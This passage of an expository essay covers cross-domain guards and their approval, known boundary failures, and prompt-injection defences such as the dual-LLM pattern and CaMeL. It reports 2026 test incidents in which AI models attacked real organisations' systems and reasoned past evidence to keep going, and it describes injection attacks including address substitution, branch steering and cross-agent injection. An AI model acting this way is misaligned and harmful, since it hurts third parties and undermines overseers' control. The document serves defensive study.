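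The operating system can enforce the route that messages take through a guard. Heckman and colleagues use an assured pipeline, in which each process can receive data only from the one before it and send data only to the one after it. Every process and data store has a label containing a secrecy level and a set of integrity categories. To write to a store, a process needs all of that store's categories in its own write label. Incoming messages arrive in a queue with the category ic1, which identifies the guard. The next store, a buffer, has the categories ic1 and ic2. Apart from the trusted process that later downgrades the messages, only the program that manages the queue can write to the buffer. A message therefore can't reach the downgrading process without going through the queue manager, even if some other program on the machine is malicious.

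This protection is only as strong as the operating system that enforces the labels. Heckman, Schell and Reed argued in 2012 that most American guards ran on systems too weak for the job. One product on the government's approved list used Red Hat Enterprise Linux with SELinux, a set of added access controls. The National Security Agency (NSA) had said that SELinux alone was very unlikely to meet "any interesting definition of secure system". Heckman and his co-authors had a commercial interest in this argument because their company promoted a rival design on an operating system that the NSA had evaluated at the highest level of the Orange Book. But Franco, at the University of Cincinnati, also considers the trusted foundations of current cross-domain systems "sub-optimal".

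### The NSA's requirements and tests

The US government tests guards through an NSA office, the National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office (NCDSMO). It took over from an earlier office, has operated since 2017 and received formal status in February 2019. According to the NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, the office sets the security requirements for guards, oversees their testing and studies threats to them.

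The requirements, called Raise the Bar, apply to guards that protect classified US information or that American suppliers sell for export. Green Hills Software's *Raise the Bar* dates the first version to 2018. In a January 2022 memorandum, the White House told agencies to report their progress towards meeting the requirements and any funding obstacles. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024), a set of Defense Department slides from February 2024, lists the 2021 baseline release, version 4.1, dated July 2022. According to the slides, the office updates the requirements annually, but Adam's October 2024 slides still list version 4.1.

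An agency that needs a guard usually buys one from the NCDSMO's list of approved products, known as the baseline, and may adapt it. Adam estimates that building a new guard takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars. A new or modified guard needs a lab-based security assessment before it goes into service. The developer requests a test and settles its scope and funding with the laboratory. Testers review the documentation, write an assessment plan and visit the developer. The developer then delivers the guard to the laboratory and trains the testers to use it. After the tests, the laboratory briefs the developer on the results, and the cross-domain community reviews the design.

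How much the laboratory tests depends on what has changed:

| Assessment | What testers examine |
|---|---|
| Full | All features, including any the customer won't use, with a focus on new or changed ones |
| Delta | All changes since the previous test |
| Regression | Fixes for problems from a full or delta assessment |
| Site-based | The guard where it will operate, or where staff configure it before installation |

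The site-based assessment is part of a separate decision about whether a particular guard may connect particular networks. Adam divides this process into four phases for most classified Defense Department networks. In the first, the agency confirms that it needs the connection and chooses a product. In the second, it designs the solution, including the rules for the data, and the guard undergoes a laboratory assessment if necessary. In the third, staff install the guard, test it on site and assess the risk of the installation. The fourth lasts as long as the guard is in service and includes patches, compliance visits and annual re-accreditation.

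Loughry distinguishes certifiers, who test a newly developed guard, from accreditors, who test the system in which it is installed. Accreditors have the authority to approve the system's operation and are responsible for accepting the residual risk, the danger that remains after testing. They represent the owners of the data, who tend to distrust one another, their own users and the guard's developers. The process is slow and expensive. Loughry, whose case studies include a failed Common Criteria evaluation and a later successful certification, attributes some of the cost to overlapping responsibilities between testers.

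### The UK's guidance on importing data

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes public guidance, whereas the NSA keeps its library of cross-domain standards on restricted government networks. The NCSC first set out 13 principles, each describing a protection a guard should provide against a type of attack. It developed them through pilots with public and private bodies and tests by commercial laboratories, according to UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security*.

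The NCSC also published a pattern for safely importing data. Glasswall, which makes file-cleaning software, summarises it as converting complex files into simple formats that can be verified, and preventing active code from running on the destination system. To verify the data, Everfox uses hardware to check that its structure is valid and either hardware or software to check that its values are valid.

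It makes sense to convert a file before verifying it because a malicious file might take over the converter. The verifier can then treat the converter's output as untrusted, and the simple format makes that output easy to check. The mailbox assistant's yes-or-no field follows the same order. As with any schema, a hijacked converter can still get wrong figures past the verifier by putting them in a well-formed document.

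In May 2026 the NCSC replaced much of this advice with *Cross domain approach and architecture*, which asks designers to consider the whole path that data takes and rejects the idea that a single appliance between two networks can eliminate risk. It assumes that attackers can find or buy attacks on previously unknown flaws and combine several of them. The NCSC is phasing out the original import and export patterns, but the older principles will remain part of its product assurance scheme in the medium term, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*. NCC Group's *Strengthening cross-domain product assurance to support Acubed IT’s entry into international markets* (2026) describes how one British company met the NCSC's testing expectations through that scheme.

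Digital Watch lists AI-enabled discovery of weaknesses among the NCSC's reasons for revising the guidance, along with supply chains and more persistent attackers. The AI threat strengthens the case for small, simple checkers, since a guard with less code has fewer flaws for an AI to find. The guidance also covers connections through programming interfaces to services in other environments, a description that would fit many uses of a remotely hosted AI model.

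### What an approval covers

An American approval is evidence that a particular version of a guard enforced its rules when skilled testers tried to break it. Outsiders can seldom judge how strong that evidence is, because the laboratory presents its results in briefings to the developer and the cross-domain community, and the test reports are largely unpublished. The public usually can't learn how many attacks a guard stopped, the main figure AI security benchmarks report.

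Approval also applies to one configuration. Heckman and colleagues complained that evaluators had to reassess guards for every variation. Reassessment is tedious but justified, because a variation can add risk even when the guard's software is unchanged. Suppose the partner asks for a 100-character remarks field in the position report. With 95 printable characters to choose from, the field could carry about 657 bits, roughly thirteen times as much as the rest of the report, and it could contain instructions for any language model that reads it. The old approval would cover little of this new risk. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that one system's risk acceptance doesn't automatically transfer to another, and that a new use can weaken the original one. A new connection elsewhere can do the same. If the partner's network later joins a third, leaked data could reach a place the accreditors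 never considered.

A guard also depends on the information it receives. If software in High marks a secret report as releasable, a guard that checks only the marking will release it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends checking where data came from and whether anyone has altered it. These checks help against a forger elsewhere on the network, but not if the program that writes the markings is compromised or misaligned.

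A guard that works perfectly will still enforce a bad policy. If the rules permit any position inside the exercise area, a false position inside that area passes every check, and the partner may send a rescue team to the wrong place. Redundant filters don't help because they all apply the same rule. A designer can narrow the rule, for instance by rejecting a position that the vehicle could not have reached since its last report. This would catch large errors but not small ones.

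## Recorded failures of isolated and guarded networks

A guard can enforce its policy only on the messages that go through it. In the best-known failures of isolated networks, people carried data around the boundary on a flash drive or a disc. Other publicly recorded failures involved an approved file that contained more than the reviewer saw, flaws in boundary products, and a boundary that staff had misconfigured.

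### Paths around the boundary

In October 2008, NSA analysts noticed a signal coming from inside the US military's classified networks. It came from Agent.btz, a malicious program that was trying to contact its creator. *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011) reports that the program had infected both the network that carries secret material for the Defense and State departments and another that carries top-secret intelligence. These networks had only "the thinnest of connections" to the public internet, according to *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010).

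Agent.btz copied itself from an infected computer onto any flash drive plugged into it, and from the drive onto the next computer. Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, wrote in the official account, *Defending a New Domain* (2010), that the infection began with a flash drive in a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. He said in a speech that someone had used a drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one (Garamone, 2010, *Lynn*). Investigators collected thousands of drives but never identified the one that started the infection. Officials told Nakashima that somebody in Afghanistan had probably used a drive at an internet café and then in a classified computer.

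Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency but declined to give Shachtman any forensic details. Some officers who worked on the clean-up doubted his claim. The program was a variant of a worm that the security company Symantec had rated "Very Low" risk in 2007. If the doubters were right, an ordinary worm reached top-secret computers without anyone targeting them.

Separation from the internet failed to protect the networks' integrity but may have protected their secrecy. Agent.btz needed instructions from an outside computer to steal anything. Officials cited by Nakashima said they had found no evidence that it ever got them, or that secret documents reached an enemy, but an officer quoted by Shachtman said it was unclear how much information had got out.

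In November 2008 the Defense Department banned flash drives worldwide. Officers in the field objected because many used the drives to download combat imagery or share reports. People who need to move data will find another route if the approved one is slow or missing, so an interface too narrow for the work can make a network less safe.

Stuxnet, a worm designed to sabotage industrial equipment, crossed a similar gap in Iran. Each copy logged the computers it had infected. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* used these logs to trace about 12,000 infections to ten initial ones, which took place between June 2009 and May 2010 at five organisations with a presence in Iran. The likely target was the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, note that the plant's control systems had no internet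 connection, so the worm would have had to arrive on a removable drive. Symantec considered the same route but labelled its reconstruction speculation. ProPublica, summarising a later *New York Times* investigation, reports that an Iranian unwittingly carried the worm in.

Stuxnet did not need feedback from the machine under attack, though Fernández Otero argued for OPSWAT's diode on the grounds that most attacks do. Symantec found that the worm contained everything it needed for the sabotage, presumably because its makers expected the final computer to be offline. The lack of a return path, which seems to have hindered Agent.btz, therefore gave no protection against Stuxnet.

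The damage from Stuxnet is less certain than many accounts suggest. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the peak number installed. Albright and his co-authors thought Stuxnet could explain this, but they could not confirm that the plant used the type of equipment the worm targeted, and Iran's centrifuges often broke anyway. Iran's president admitted only to problems with "a limited number" of centrifuges. At a 2025 congressional hearing, published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Fully Operational* (2026), the chairman still said that Stuxnet had "reportedly" destroyed a thousand.

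Sources also disagree about how the worm spread worldwide. The New York Times' *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012), drawing on participants in the American programme behind Stuxnet, reported that a programming error had let the worm escape from Natanz. Grooten (2014), in *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets*, reports that the logs instead show every infection beginning outside the plant, and the worm spreading widely from one of the five organisations, a company called Behpajooh. The logs are the better evidence, although they cover only part of the outbreak. Symantec had counted roughly 100,000 infected computers by September 2010.

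In 2010, Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, copied a mass of files from a classified network to disc without needing malicious software, and passed them to WikiLeaks, a group that publishes secret documents. A court-martial convicted Manning in 2013. Nakashima observes that the defences developed after Agent.btz did not prevent the transfer. Removable media were again the route, as emptywheel's blog post *Operation Buckshot Yankee and WikiLeaks* points out, and a ban on flash drives does not stop someone from copying files to disc.

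Manning was authorised to use the network and acted without an outside attacker, so this case is the closest of the three to a misaligned module. Checks on incoming data could not have helped, and neither could a guard on the network's official connections, because the files never passed through those connections.

### Permitted content that held more than the reviewer saw

On April 30, 2005, the US-led military command in Iraq published its report on the death of Nicola Calipari, an Italian secret agent shot at a checkpoint there. The report was a PDF with black boxes over the classified passages, but the text was still in the file, and readers could recover it with everyday software.

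Route Fifty's *Acrobat user gaffe exposes classified Defense information* (2005) reports that an Italian blogger discovered this shortly after publication. The command took the report down that weekend, but many people had already downloaded it, according to The Register's *That classified US military report's secrets in full* (2005). A spokesman, Colonel Donald Alston, called the command's procedures "inadequate" in Stars and Stripes' *Bloggers recover classified info from U.S. report* (2005). Officials there described the full release as an accident but could not say exactly how it happened.

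The reviewers had identified the passages to withhold, but they approved the report by how its pages looked and released a file that still contained the hidden text. A guard that checked only the marking would also have released the file, because the command had issued the report as unclassified. A guard that searched the underlying text might have stopped it if the hidden passages contained something on its list of forbidden words.

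Rebuilding the document from only what the reviewer had seen would have been more reliable. An image of each page, for example, would have shown the black boxes with nothing beneath them. The same problem can arise when a person approves a message for a language model on screen, because the model may receive text that isn't displayed. A yes-or-no field makes it easy to show the reviewer exactly what the receiver gets.

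### Flaws in the boundary product

Researchers have at least twice found flaws in the Fox DataDiode, a Dutch data diode, both times in the software around the one-way link. In 2014, Tudor Enache of the security company HelpAG found one in the web page for configuring the diode's proxy server. An attacker who deceived an administrator could take control of the proxy on the side of the diode the attacker could already reach, and might be able to stop the flow of data. CISA's *Fox DataDiode Proxy Server CSRF Vulnerability* (2014), an advisory from the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, notes that any remaining data could still travel only in the permitted direction. The maker, Fox-IT, fixed the flaw in its next release, and the agency knew of no public attack that used it.

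In July 2022, Ianis Bernard of NATO reported two more serious flaws after an audit. One allowed an attacker to crash the software on the receiving side, according to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2022-47525* (2023). The other could allow an attacker to run code on the receiving computer without any action by a user, according to NVD's *CVE-2022-47526* (2023). NCC Group, Fox-IT's parent company, adds in its *Software Vulnerability Report* (2023) that the second flaw mattered only if the operator had enabled file transfers. The company had fixed both flaws by August 26, about six weeks after Bernard's report.

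NCC Group also states that no data could have leaked in any scenario, and the hardware supports that claim about secrecy. The danger to integrity depends on the diode's direction. If the diode sends readings out of a plant, an attacker would already have to be inside the plant to reach the receiving computer. If it brings files into a secret network, the attacker needs only a way to send data through it.

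In 2021, Armin Stock of Atos Germany found a more basic flaw in genugate, a firewall made by the German company Genua. Anyone who could reach its administration page could log in as any user with any password. According to NVD's *CVE-2021-27215*, one login method "returns OK for any authentication request". Genua says that the firewall, which is not a cross-domain guard, meets NATO's rules for protecting material marked "Restricted". SecurityWeek's *Vendor Quickly Patches Serious Vulnerability in NATO-Approved Firewall* reports that Genua issued a fix within days and knew of no attacks.

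Approved installations of genugate must keep the administration page on a strictly separate network. An operator who followed that rule was much safer than one who relied on the login page. The protection came from this separation, which genugate could not enforce, just as OPSWAT's product could not enforce the assumptions in its security target.

These cases cover only some of the known flaws. Little has been published about flaws in the guards that protect classified networks, and even the 2014 diode advisory first appeared on a restricted portal.

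On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of the isolated test environment meant to contain them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models then reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

### Misconfiguration in the 2026 Claude tests

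OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. On July 30, it reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. In September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic added a fourth, from January 2026, which its first search had missed.

All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, Irregular. The model's task in each was to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve secret information. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

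| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not studied this in depth by September |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
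| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application after scanning about 9,000 targets | At first took the internet for a replica, then realised it was real and stopped |

In its July report, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been given false information and had arguably been reasonable to believe it. Anthropic revised this view in September, after concluding that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now judged the models' conduct misaligned because they had interpreted evidence selectively, in favour of carrying on, and had pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal anything, no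 coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned one.

The strongest evidence for the new judgement came from reruns. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record after editing what it could see. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. The research model may have stopped by chance in the original run, since it continued in most of its reruns.

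These models pursued the goal they were given by means their developers did not intend, which is enough to make a boundary necessary. They don't fit neatly into either of the usual threat categories, because no outsider had compromised them and they had no goal of their own.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring systems would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably did. Other monitors, which read a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The model's mistake reached the monitors checking it through this free-text reasoning.

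Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended. A prompt cannot provide that isolation because it does not change which connections the network allows. Anthropic's July report lists checks that might have prevented the incidents, including testing every possible route to the internet before the exercises began and monitoring the logs as they ran.

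In a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test. That incident does not belong in this group because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### Why the record gives no failure rate

Governments seldom publish failures of their classified systems, and they choose which ones to describe. The 2008 infection was classified until Lynn wrote about it. Lynn said it was not the only successful intrusion and that adversaries had taken thousands of files from the networks of the United States, its allies and its contractors. He did not describe the other cases in similar detail.

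A failure rate also requires a count of the times a system could have failed. Outsiders don't know how many guards and diodes classified networks use, or how many messages those devices handle. Anthropic's July review comes closest to providing this count. It found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about 0.004%. But that is the share of runs that ended in a break-in, which is a poor measure of how often isolation failed. The review also missed at least one case, though a wider search of about 481 million transcripts later found no others of similar severity.

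The way each case came to light introduces another bias:

| Case | What crossed the boundary | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Calipari report, 2005 | Classified text, outwards | A blogger examined the published file |
| US military networks, 2008 | A worm, inwards | NSA analysts noticed its signals |
| Stuxnet, 2009–2010 | A worm, inwards | It spread far beyond its target |
| Manning's files, 2010 | Classified documents, outwards | They reached WikiLeaks |
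| Fox DataDiode, 2014 and 2022 | Nothing, as far as is known | Outside researchers found the flaws |
| Claude tests, 2026 | Attacks on real systems, outwards | Anthropic searched its own records |

Most of the known breaches were easy to notice, and the exception became known only because Anthropic went looking. The two affected organisations it had contacted by July had not noticed the break-ins. A Trojan horse that hid a few bits in each valid position report would be even harder to notice, because every message would pass the guard's checks and look normal in its logs. None of these cases involves such a leak, but the public record would probably look the same if some had occurred.

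## The dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL

Prompting failed to isolate the models in the 2026 Claude tests, and it is also unreliable at stopping a model from obeying instructions in the text it reads. The dual-LLM pattern therefore keeps untrusted text away from the model that acts. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed the pattern in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) as something developers could build even if nobody found a way to make models resistant to such instructions. He thought the best existing defence was to ask the user to approve each action, but expected users to start clicking "OK" without reading.

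### One email through the dual-LLM pattern

The pattern divides the work between a privileged and a quarantined model, as in the mailbox example, and assumes that the quarantined model may misbehave at any moment. The controller, an ordinary program that sits between them, carries out the privileged model's instructions and moves data around.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email:

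1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model, which orders the latest email and names the result $VAR1.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores its text under that name.
3. The privileged model orders a summary of $VAR1 from the quarantined model.
4. The controller replaces the name with the email's text. The quarantined model writes the summary, which the controller stores as $VAR2.
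5. The controller tells the privileged model that the summary is ready, but does not show it.
6. The privileged model orders the controller to display $VAR2, and the user sees the summary.

The privileged model has received two names and a notice that a step has finished. If that notice is always the same, it carries 0 bits, like the return path of a data diode. An email containing an instruction to delete the mailbox may take over the quarantined model, but that model can't delete anything. The privileged model never receives the quarantined model's output, with one exception that Willison allows. If the output is a choice from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check it and pass it on.

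The pattern does not protect the person who reads the summary. A compromised quarantined model could write a summary that persuades the user to paste private data into a stranger's website. Links and images can also leak data, because a web address can contain text from the mailbox. The assistant should therefore display only links and images that point to approved sites. Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

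### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, describes a gap in the dual-LLM pattern and a system that closes it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, acknowledged the flaw and explained it with the paper's example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model never sees the notes, so an injection in them can't make it add a new action. But the quarantined model has to find the address in the notes, and an injection can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the planned steps exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

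The new system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), has the privileged model write the whole plan as a program before anything reads the notes. The model works only from the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes in a restricted form of Python, a language that current models already know well. A simplified plan for Bob's document might be:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting with Bob")
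address  = quarantined("Bob's email address", notes)
title    = quarantined("document Bob wants", notes)
document = get_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program and uses tags called capabilities to track which values came from which others. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), one kind of tag records a value's sources and another records who may read it. In Bob's case, the tags on the address and the title show that both came from the notes. The document's tags show that it came from the user's files and that the notes influenced which document was chosen.

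Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against security policies. One policy might allow an email only if the recipient is on the user's list of trusted addresses. Another might allow a private document to go only to people who may already read it. If an injection has replaced Bob's address with a stranger's, the call fails both checks, and the interpreter blocks it or asks the user. These policies serve the same purpose as a cross-domain guard's release policy. They are ordinary code, which Willison considered a major advantage over using another model to detect attacks. A detector that catches 99% of injections is inadequate because attackers will search for the other 1%.

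The design also helps with privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a plan, so the user could run a small quarantined model on their own computer. The company that hosts the privileged model would then never receive the notes.

The plan exists before any action is taken, so software can inspect it first. *CaMeLoT* converts each plan into a form that a model checker can test. The model checker is a program that explores every possible path through the plan and checks it against rules about the order of actions. CaMeL runs only the plans that pass.

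Such checks matter most if the privileged model is misaligned. The design isolates the quarantined model but relies on the privileged one to turn the request into a suitable plan. A misaligned privileged model could write a harmful plan in response to an innocent request, and the checks would stop only the steps that broke a rule.

### Results on AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, by which they meant that it stops the benchmark's attacks. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two injections succeeded in the CaMeL team's tests. In one, the user had asked the assistant to make a payment described in a document that the attacker had changed. The CaMeL team considered this outside the threats it was defending against. The other was arguably a scoring error, because the assistant quoted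 hotel reviews word for word and the benchmark counted the quotation as following the injected instructions.

Later reruns also found strong security, but CaMeL completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as an undefended agent. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Flash and found that it reduced utility from 61.9% to 30.9% and the attack success rate from 41.5% to zero. CaMeL lets the privileged model rewrite a plan that fails, and part of the utility loss came from cutting the number of attempts from ten to three to save computation. The original CaMeL paper reported a utility of about 35%, still far below the undefended figure.

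Two other reruns had similar results. With GPT-4o-mini, *AgentSys* (2026) measured a drop in utility from 63.5% to 30.0% and in attack success from 30.7% to zero. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks and stopped all 629 attacks.

Garby and colleagues measured how much of the cost comes from the policy checks. They ran AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times each with two models, once with the checks on and once with them off. They also ran the tasks with injections, although not all of these runs finished:

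| | Checks off | Checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs completed, GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Ordinary runs completed, MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Successful injections, GPT-5.2 | 1 of 240 | 0 of 231 |
| Successful injections, MiMo-v2.5 | 4 of 382 | 0 of 357 |

The checks reduced utility by 29 percentage points with one model and 33 with the other. They made many tasks impossible because those tasks required the assistant to act on information from an untrusted source. Asking the user to approve such actions would recover some of these tasks, but would also bring back the habit of clicking "OK" that Willison wanted to avoid. Debenedetti and colleagues list fatigue from approval requests among CaMeL's limitations, along with the work of writing and maintaining the policies.

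Even without the policy checks, only 5 of 622 injections succeeded. Garby and colleagues explain why most had little chance. The suite pairs each of its 16 tasks with nine attacks, and in 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needs a tool or file that a normal plan for the task would never use. For example, a plan to summarise recent transactions contains no payment for an attacker to redirect. The separation between the two models usually stops such attacks by itself, which leaves far fewer for the policy checks to block.

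This doesn't mean a developer can safely leave out the checks. Most tests of prompt injection defences use attacks that try to add an action, which a fixed plan already prevents. The checks are for attacks that corrupt the data in an action the user requested, and AgentDojo contains fewer of those.

The benchmark is also becoming too easy to show how much the newest models need CaMeL. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and found that GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any defence. They warn that this does not show general immunity, because attackers who adapted their methods in a large public competition succeeded against every frontier model tested.

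### Why the next step cannot depend on what was read

A plan written in advance works only if the privileged model can foresee the steps. Suppose Julia emails a list of jobs. If the user says "add Julia's jobs to my to-do list", the quarantined model extracts the jobs and the program adds them to the list. If the user says "do what Julia asks", the plan must contain the jobs themselves, which are listed only in the email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this a fundamental limitation. The privileged model can't choose the steps without reading the untrusted text, and reading it would break the isolation.

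One AgentDojo banking task asks the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. In Garby and colleagues' tests without policy checks, the privileged model got around the limit by writing a program that could call any of the tools, depending on what the file said. This gave the file's author the control that the pattern is supposed to remove. Two of the five successful injections came from this task.

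A software repair agent can fail completely at its task if no information crosses the interface. Hu and colleagues hid injected instructions in 232 bug reports from real projects and gave the reports to agents. An undefended agent using GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of the bugs and carried out 97.0% of the injected instructions. They also built a strict two-part agent. Its quarantined part could read the report but could send nothing to the part that edited the code, which could not read the report itself. This agent carried out none of the injected instructions, but it also fixed none of the bugs.

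Conditional branches help when the privileged model can guess what might happen. For example, a plan can take one route if a file exists and another if it doesn't. Foerster and colleagues relied heavily on branches to adapt CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Such agents normally look at the screen before each action. Their privileged model instead writes a plan that covers what the screen might show, and a quarantined model answers questions such as whether a login page is open. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 tool calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

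Foerster and colleagues report that this kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. That figure counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. The same agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 31 of 109 tasks (28%) on the first attempt.

Planning ahead seems to lower the success rate less for better models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, without policy checks. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the failures happened because the program couldn't add a step when the data required one. In some others, an agent that couldn't find data for the requested dates returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued without detecting the substitution. An ordinary agent could have read the reply and tried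 something else.

### Corrupted data in a valid plan

Fixing the plan protects the choice of actions but not the data that passes through them. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks an assistant to email today's schedule to the boss. An injection in a calendar entry can't change the recipient or add a second email, because the plan fixes both, but it can still rewrite the whole message. CaMeL's policies wouldn't necessarily catch this, since the boss is a trusted recipient who is allowed to read the schedule.

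Corrupted data can also decide which branch the program takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. The branches that make CaMeL more flexible therefore also increase an attacker's possible influence. By the capacity formula, a plan with n two-way branches and no loops has at most 2ⁿ routes, so an attacker who controlled every test would have at most n bits of influence over the route. That is about 4 bits for an average AgentDojo plan and 40 for one of the computer-use plans. The real figure is lower, especially on AgentDojo, where about four-fifths of the branches depend on values inside the plan.

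Even one wrong branch can matter. In tests by Foerster and colleagues, advertisements designed to mislead the quarantined model got the agent to click on them. The researchers tried two defences, comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and consulting a second model, and attacks got past both. CaMeL's policies can restrict who receives an email, but they are hard to apply to clicks because the same kind of click may close a pop-up or open a malicious site.

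The policies also depend on accurate tags. Garby and colleagues found that information can leak at the edges of what CaMeL tracks, and they designed another system, LLMbda, to have provable guarantees. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include CaMeL co-author Ilia Shumailov, responded to two of the criticisms. They acknowledged that their extension of CaMeL inherits one of the weaknesses and called fixing it important future work. The other weakness doesn't affect the extension, because the extension doesn't retry failed plans.

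### When one CaMeL agent calls another

Connecting several protected agents can reintroduce the original vulnerability. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents without policy checks. One agent read a database, one sent messages, and an orchestrator gave the other two their tasks. A user asked the system to send a colleague, Julia, a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained an injection, which did not affect the plans of the database agent or the orchestrator because their privileged models never received the data.

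The orchestrator's program then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treats any request from the orchestrator as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the summary, including the injection. The model wrote a plan that sent the summary to Julia and also emailed it to an outside address. The untrusted text had become trusted by passing from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this vulnerability exists in any such team with a tool that returns untrusted data, provided its agents can freely use the results of one call in the next.

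Their remedy is to split each request into a field of instructions, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads, and a field of named values, which that model can use but not see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the values keep their tags when they move to the next agent. On the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate over five models was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with the split requests. Splitting the requests lowered the share of maintenance tasks completed successfully by only a further 3.2 points on average.

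### The pattern among other designs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues place the dual-LLM pattern among six designs that share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so each design gives up some abilities.

| Pattern | Restriction | What an attacker can still influence |
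|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a list of actions and never sees the results | Which listed action it picks, if the attacker wrote the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before it reads any data | The content of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer about the attacker's own document |
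| Dual LLM | The privileged model handles untrusted text only by name | The text behind the name |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | The data in the program and the choice of branch |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | The database query or tool call made from the prompt |

Map-reduce is a simple form of the dual-LLM pattern, and code-then-execute is an extreme form of it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the dual-LLM pattern in five of their ten case studies, including an email assistant, a system for screening job applications and a software engineering agent.

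Map-reduce lets an attacker do less than named references do, but it suits fewer tasks. In one example, a user wants to send this month's invoices to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice, and the assistant then emails the files marked "yes". An attacker can get a malicious file into that email by causing a false "yes", but could have done the same by submitting a real invoice.

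## Handoffs restricted to numbers and fixed choices

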